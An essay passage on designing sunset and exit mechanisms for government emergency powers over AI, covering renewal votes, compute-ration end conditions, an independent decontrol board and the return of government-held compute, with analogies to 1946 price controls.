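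A government already has police, prisons and an army, so one that also controlled the best AI would be harder to stop than a company that did. That is an argument against merging the leading AI companies into one national project, even though inspectors could watch a single project more easily. Leaving the strongest AI with two or three companies also concentrates power, and voters cannot remove a chief executive.

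### Designing a way out

Congress could make any AI powers lapse unless it renewed them every few months. Annual renewal looks too slow, because at the rate METR has measured, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would grow about tenfold in a year and threefold in six months. But Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act more than fifty times and rarely reconsidered it, so each renewal should require a recorded vote and a published list of the orders in force. The president should not be able to renew the powers alone, the way presidents can renew declared national emergencies. Presidents have extended the Iran emergency every year since 1979.

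Short renewals encourage companies to wait for limits to lapse, as meat producers did under Truman. A company that expected a limit to lapse in June would train its model in May and release it as soon as the limit ended. Congress could reduce that incentive by having unrenewed limits loosen in steps over three or four months.

A measurable end condition would suit a ration of compute. The ration might end after two quarters in which users returned a tenth of their hours unused and the market price of renting a chip stayed steady. Checking both would matter because people who benefited from the ration could waste hours to prolong it. U.S. Congress (1946) took a similar approach to price controls, requiring the president to report by April 1947 which goods were still critically short, but Truman had ended most price ceilings long before then.

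A safety limit is harder to measure. An order holding back one model could end once independent testers can no longer reproduce the danger that led to it. The company would then work to pass that particular test, so the testers should not publish all of it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had no such published condition, and it ended after 18 days with a letter.

Congress could also let one body impose controls and another end them. The 1946 law set up an independent Price Decontrol Board, which that August freed dairy products and grain but restored the ceilings on meat. The board could decide which ceilings should return, but it could not make farmers obey them or fix the law. A modern board would also need its own testers, computers and AI models, because an agency that supplied all three could control what the board saw. Its members would need protection from dismissal too. In 2025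 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two independent boards while they challenged their removal in court. Congress could put the reviewers under its own authority, as it does with its auditors, but then they could probably only publish their findings and leave the decision to Congress or a judge.

Government-held compute should go back automatically. The 60-day rule for clearing factories worked because everyone knew it in advance and its purpose was clear, whereas the sale of surplus property stalled in disputes over who should get what. Rented compute is easier to return than a factory, because a cloud company can reassign the chips when a contract expires. But a company would get back a smaller share of the world's compute than it gave up. If the world's supply kept growing 2.6-fold a year, chips that made up 1 percent of it would make up only about 0.15 percent two years later.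 To compensate the company, the government would have to pay rent in the meantime or return a larger number of newer chips.

It would also still have any model it had trained on them. Steel left the government's control when it went into a ship, and the ship could be sold or scrapped. A model can be copied and kept secretly, so the return rule would have to set out who may use the model afterwards, and inspectors would have to check that no agency had kept a copy.
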